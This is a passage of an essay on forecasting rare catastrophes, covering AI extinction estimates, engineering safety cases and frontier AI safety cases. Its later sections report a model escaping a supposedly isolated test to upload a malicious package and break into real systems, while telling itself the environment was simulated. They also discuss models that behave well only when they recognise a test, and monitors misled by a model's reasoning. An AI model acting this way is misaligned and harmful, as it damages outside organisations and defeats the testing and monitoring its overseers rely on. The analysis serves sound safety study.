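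The reply is right that the quiz results don't turn a stated 0.01 percent into a true 10 percent. If they did, they would also inflate the chance that an asteroid destroys the Earth next year, which astronomers can put far below 1 percent. Moving a 99.99 percent forecast a fixed distance toward 50 percent doesn't correct it either, because an even chance isn't the natural starting point for a question about extinction.

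But this reply doesn't justify extreme confidence on either side. If no past forecasts resemble these, then nobody has evidence that their own judgment on this subject is reliable to one part in ten thousand. A novel question should make forecasters less sure of their estimates, and it would be odd if having no record justified more confidence than having a good one. Extreme confidence therefore has to come from the arguments themselves, and the arguments on both sides have several steps that informed people dispute. Past forecasts can't establish whether the risk is nearer 1 percent or 50 percent.

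The next test of the tournament forecasts comes in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does affirm it, another near-certain forecast about progress will have failed, but that will again be only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

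Survival so far is only weak evidence against near-certain forecasts of AI catastrophe. If the yearly risk is constant, a 99.99 percent chance of catastrophe within a century implies a risk of 8.8 percent a year, which leaves an 83 percent chance of surviving the first two years. Surviving them therefore lowers the odds of that forecast, relative to one that predicts no danger, by a factor of only 1.2.

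### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give these probabilities no weight. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, as an insurer does, or by deriving it from a tested theory, as physicists do for asteroid impacts. Neither method is available for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on this judgment makes it look more rigorous than it is. Good results in ordinary forecasting tournaments can't show whether a forecaster's estimate of a very rare event is wrong by a factor of ten.

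*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) makes a similar complaint about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 percent. Shendruk thinks the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. Hinton, who has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is making "a wild guess".

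One reply is that officials who refuse to name a number still act on an implicit one, since doing nothing about AI risk implies a small chance of catastrophe and banning advanced AI implies a large one. Tetlock and colleagues use this argument to defend forecasts of rare events in general. An explicit figure at least lets critics examine its basis, as the "five points per step" test does for a chain of 11 claims.

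Narayanan and Kapoor still favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which would be useful even if the extinction risk were negligible. They worry that a small probability of an enormous loss can seem to justify almost any restriction. Gowers's own calculation shows how easily this happens. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure whether a research programme has reduced the risk by 0.1 percent, by a thousandth of that, or not at all.

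The difference between a p(doom) of 12 percent and one of 17 percent is not a good reason to choose one costly policy over another. Published estimates vary too much, and respondents change their answers too easily when the question is reworded. But a very rough range can still decide some questions. For about 8.2 billion people, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, and a one in a million chance means 8,200. Research that costs a few billion dollars could be well worth funding in the first case and hard to justify in the second. Dismissing the problem therefore requires a near-certain forecast of safety, and no one has a forecasting record that supports that much confidence.

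Raising the estimated probability of catastrophe from 90 to 99.99 percent adds only a ninth to the expected deaths, so it hardly affects the case for caution. But someone who believes humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving superintelligence may work on making it safe, while someone who believes the chance is one in 10,000 will probably see no point in trying. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and thinks a pause isn't enough. A ban could also be a reasonable response to a 20 percent risk, but giving up on safety research makes sense only if the near-certain estimate is right.

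## Very small failure probabilities in safety cases

Engineers have to forecast disasters that have not happened yet, often with far more than 99 percent confidence. Some flight-control equipment on airliners, for example, must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Companies usually justify such figures to regulators with a safety case. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, define one as documented evidence that makes a sound and persuasive argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

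A safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For equipment that acts only in an emergency, the main claim is usually about the probability of failure on demand. A reactor's shutdown system, for example, might be required to have fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 emergencies in which it is needed. Engineers support that claim with test results, checks of the design and software, and the past record of the methods they used.

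*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an example from the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software that shut down the reactor was supposed to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 emergencies, but the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could now claim higher reliability for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the new figure, and later tests supported it. At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

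### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

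NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a loss rate of 1.5 percent. The chance of two or more losses was about 1 in a million at the managers' figure and 39 percent at the engineers'. Challenger's loss prompted the inquiry, so the 110 flights that followed are a fairer test. NASA lost one of them, which was over 300 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. NASA redesigned the booster rockets after 1986, so the later flights may have been safer than the ones the engineers had in mind. Two losses are also too few to give a precise rate, since they are consistent with anything from about 0.2 to 5 percent.

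The managers could have used the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but each Shuttle needed two rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the record came from uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

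Officials also treated damage that had not yet caused an accident as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

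Feynman made a rough estimate of the main engines' failure rate from their short record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half and 3 in the second. Engineers had probably fixed many of the faults, but Feynman guessed that there would be at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so his guess implies a failure rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's managers had claimed 1 in 100,000.

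### Reactor core damage

Analysts calculate the risk of a nuclear reactor accident by listing the ways the reactor could lose its cooling, estimating how often each pump, valve and operator fails, and combining these figures. The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen for US regulators and published in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have since operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about one core melt. The actual number of core melts depends on how one counts them.

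| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, with smaller partial melts at Fermi 1 (US) and twice at Saint-Laurent (France) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Melted cores at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (three) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
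| Accidents, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |

Counting Fukushima as one accident makes sense for a test of the forecast, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors. An estimate of how many reactors will melt should count all five meltdowns. The case for leaving out Chernobyl is that the study covered American water-cooled reactors, and the Soviet design was very different. But operators have had better training since Three Mile Island and plants have had better flood defences since Fukushima, so the same reasoning, taken too far, could exclude every accident once engineers understand its cause.

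With three accidents, the 1975 figure looks about three times too low, and an error of that size could be chance. The Shuttle managers' figure was much further off, by a factor of more than 1,000. The record is too short to test the newest designs, whose makers claim core-damage rates below one in a million per year. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take about 3 million reactor-years without an accident, or nearly 7,000 years of operation for all the world's reactors.

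### What testing can show

If a system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, it has about a 1 percent chance of getting through 4,602 tests without a failure. Passing that many tests is therefore enough for 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues point out that this assumes each situation comes up in testing as often as it does in real use. It also assumes that the testers notice every failure.

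Much smaller failure rates are out of reach. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. For an observer who knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without a failure.

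Littlewood and Strigini show that a requirement of one failure in a billion hours isn't absurd. A system that just meets it still has about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has several such systems.

Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, take a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They say that cost rarely allows more than ten copies, and with ten the average wait would be 114,000 years.

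Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly twelve times as much running time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

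A good record with earlier products doesn't justify very high confidence either. If a company has used a method $n$ times and succeeded every time, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give a 92 percent chance. Most companies have only a few earlier products similar enough to count.

Butler and Finelli's figures depend on how often the system has to act. A system that gets one input a day, but can be tested ten times a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing for the same one in a billion claim. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted. Requirements have also risen. The protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain was allowed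 to fail in at most one in a billion emergencies, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

### What 99 percent confidence in 1 in 1,000 is worth

An engineer who is 99 percent sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands still has to say how likely it is to fail on the next one. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues answer with a worst case. Let $y$ be the claimed limit on the failure rate and $x$ the engineer's doubt, the chance that the true rate is above $y$. If the claim is true, the failure rate is at most $y$. If it is false, the engineer has said nothing about how bad the system is, so the rate could be as high as 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

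$$(1-x)\,y + x \times 1 = x + y - xy$$

This is the argument-error formula, assuming that failure is certain if the argument is unsound. For a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 held with 99 percent confidence, the limit is $0.01 + 0.001 - 0.00001$, or about 1.1 percent, which is about 11 times the claimed rate. The table shows the limit for other claims.

| Claimed failure rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
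|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.95% | 1.99% | 1.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.10% | 1.10% | 0.20% |
| 1 in a million | 5.00% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

At 99 percent confidence, tightening the claim from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million barely lowers the overall risk, because almost all of it comes from the 1 percent chance that the claim is wrong. The reasoning at Sizewell B therefore works only at very high confidence. To treat 1 in 1,000 as certain based on a claim of 1 in 10,000, an engineer would have to be 99.91 percent sure of the stronger claim. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999 percent. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever claim that much confidence, or that anyone would believe them.

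Real experts also showed a gap between confidence and risk. Twelve specialists in safety systems judged a case based on a nuclear research project. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. Their judgments as a whole still implied an average failure rate of 1 in 100, because the small chance that the system was very bad raised the average.

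The worst case is pessimistic, since few faulty systems fail every time. If an engineer could show that the true failure rate was at most 100 times the claimed 1 in 1,000, the limit would fall from 1.1 percent to about 0.2 percent. But Bloomfield and colleagues think such an assumption is hard to defend. Experience of the system in use is a better way to lower the limit. Bishop and colleagues calculate the limit for an engineer who starts 99 percent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000.

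| Uses so far, all without failure | Highest chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% |

A system that always fails would fail on its first use, so a few successes rule out the worst possibilities. The limit never falls below 1 in 2,000, however, because the engineer gave no reason to believe in a lower rate. Someone who also thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the system has no faults can lower the limit to about 0.003 percent after 1,000 uses. That belief might be reasonable for a small program whose code has passed a mathematical check.

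The doubt is about the system itself, so it applies to all uses together, and the limit for one use can't simply be multiplied up for many. If each of 100 uses had an independent 1.1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 67 percent. In the worst case, there is a 1 percent chance that the system always fails and a 99 percent chance that it fails 1 time in 1,000 uses, so the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is about 10 percent.

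### Safety cases for AI

AI companies have begun to write similar arguments about their most capable models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used a method called Assurance 2.0 to test how much confidence such an argument can support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) developed the method, in which assessors check the logic of a case, estimate probabilities for its parts, ask critics to attack it and list the remaining doubts.

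Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The part supports the claim that a company would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. It has seven components, all of which must hold. For 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, each component needs about 99.3 percent. Seven doubts of 0.7 percent add up to 4.9 percent, which is an upper limit on the total doubt even when the components depend on one another. A complete case with 70 components would need about 99.93 percent for each.

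Barrett and colleagues suspect that such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, and the calibration record supports them. People who state 99 percent confidence from judgment alone are usually wrong at least 10 percent of the time. If seven independent judgments were each right 90 percent of the time, all seven would be right only 48 percent of the time.

Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts so that others could reproduce the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to check, but models with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so the panel's agreement is weak evidence. The researchers still think estimating probabilities is useful because it shows which doubts matter most.

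A company can also make a weaker claim that it can support with more confidence. It is hard to be very confident that a model poses no cyber risk. A claim that the chance of damage above some sum is no more than 1 percent allows for some risk, and the evidence might support it with 95 percent confidence or more.

#### What developers' reports claim

Anthropic's public reports mostly state the risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The evaluation group METR examined the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

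In February 2026, Anthropic also called the risk of catastrophe from models automating research "very low". It gave METR additional unpublished material, but METR's reviewers did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also describes a gap in one of the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The company took eleven months to notice the gap, which concerned chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's best tests of whether models can automate research were also no longer informative, because the models scored near the top.

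Anthropic noted in the August report that the evidence could still plausibly support calling the risk "very low". But a reader can agree that the risk is probably low and still have a doubt $x$ of 10 or 20 percent about the argument. That much doubt matters more than the difference between "low" and "very low".

#### Tests that were not isolated

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its safety tests had rested on a false assumption. The tests were cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to break into a target machine and find a secret. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a mistake in setting up an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open, and models broke into the systems of real organisations.

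Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed a group of records, and a later search found a fourth incident, from January. In September, Anthropic reported that it had then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

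In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most users of the Python programming language install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real.

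Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the incident with stronger signs that the environment was real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

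These incidents violated both of Bishop and colleagues' conditions for failure-free testing. The testers didn't notice every failure, since the company overlooked one incident for months. The tests were also unrepresentative, because none had included a mixture of real and simulated signs with no permitted solution. A safety case could have listed thousands of clean results from such tests and still provided little evidence about this behaviour.

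### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can sometimes detect that an emergency is simulated, which a reactor's shutdown software can't do. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested weakened the evidence. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its test results don't show how it would behave in real use.

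Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would cause serious harm in some real situation, and testers run thousands of realistic tests. If a harmful model never recognised a test, clean results would almost rule out the danger. But suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a harmful model recognises the tests and behaves well throughout. The chance that the model is harmful after a clean record is then

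$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9} = 8.2\%$$

More tests of the same kind can't lower that figure, because one ability explains all the clean results. Ten thousand such tests have an effective sample size close to one. For reactor software, 4,602 failure-free trials would establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but here they would barely reduce the doubt.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, against about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. On the real internet, they might have stopped in some of those runs, but in others they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated too. Anthropic was cautious about applying these results to real situations, so the 30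 percent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real rate.

### How much the safeguards add

Defenders of AI safety cases can reply that no case depends on a single test. A company can combine tests of a model's capabilities, tests of its behavior, and monitoring while it is in use. If each line of evidence had a 5 percent chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 8,000.

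Engineers have tried the same idea with software by having separate teams write different versions of a program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, note that the informal case for adding a second argument is similar. Experiments found that using multiple versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at the low failure rates where it matters most.

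The Anthropic incidents provide a small test of independence for AI safeguards, because researchers checked which monitors would have caught them. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them, like the model, to classify the environment as simulated. One fault in the model therefore defeated two layers. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity classifiers on a later model would have blocked all three incidents that researchers studied in depth. Some layers therefore add protection, particularly those that don't rely on the model's account of itself. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the exercises, as is standard in such tests.

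Another response is to build in a safety margin. Engineers design a bridge to carry several times its expected load, which allows for errors in their calculations. This works because a slightly heavier load strains a bridge only slightly more, whereas in software a tiny change of input can turn a correct result into a disastrous one. For AI, the closest thing to a margin is a model that falls well short of the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. The cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues studied relies on this kind of margin, since its claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. The margin shrinks as models become more capable, and once they score near the maximum on the best tests, nobody can measure how much of it is left.

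Monitoring after release can reduce doubt, as failure-free use does in Bishop and colleagues' table. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a cautious rating at first and raising it after a period of use. Millions of people use AI models every day, so frequent faults should appear quickly. But a model that causes harm only when it gets a rare opportunity could work without incident for a long time, and companies replace their models every few months, so much of the record has to be built again. Barrett and colleagues found that the company in their cyber example relied on monitoring because it couldn't foresee new kinds of attack, but for the same reason couldn't be sure that the monitoring would detect them.

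A final objection to numbers is that words are more honest when the evidence is this thin. Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect oppose assigning probabilities to design faults, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and conclude that regulators should go on approving systems that follow good practice. Littlewood and Strigini answer that there is real uncertainty in either case, and that deciding which practices make accidents rarer means comparing how often accidents happen, which is a question of probability.

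A verbal claim is reasonable if readers don't take it to mean a very small number. Officials in Friedman's study who gave a statement a "remote chance" were wrong 12 percent of the time, and "very low" has no agreed meaning. A developer that uses such a term can at least state how confident it is in its safety argument and how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument is unsound. If it is 95 percent sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the chance of catastrophe would be 1 percent if it isn't, the total risk is at least 1 in 2,000. To claim a risk of one in a million with the same confidence, it would have to show that the risk would be below 1 in 50,000 even if the argument failed.
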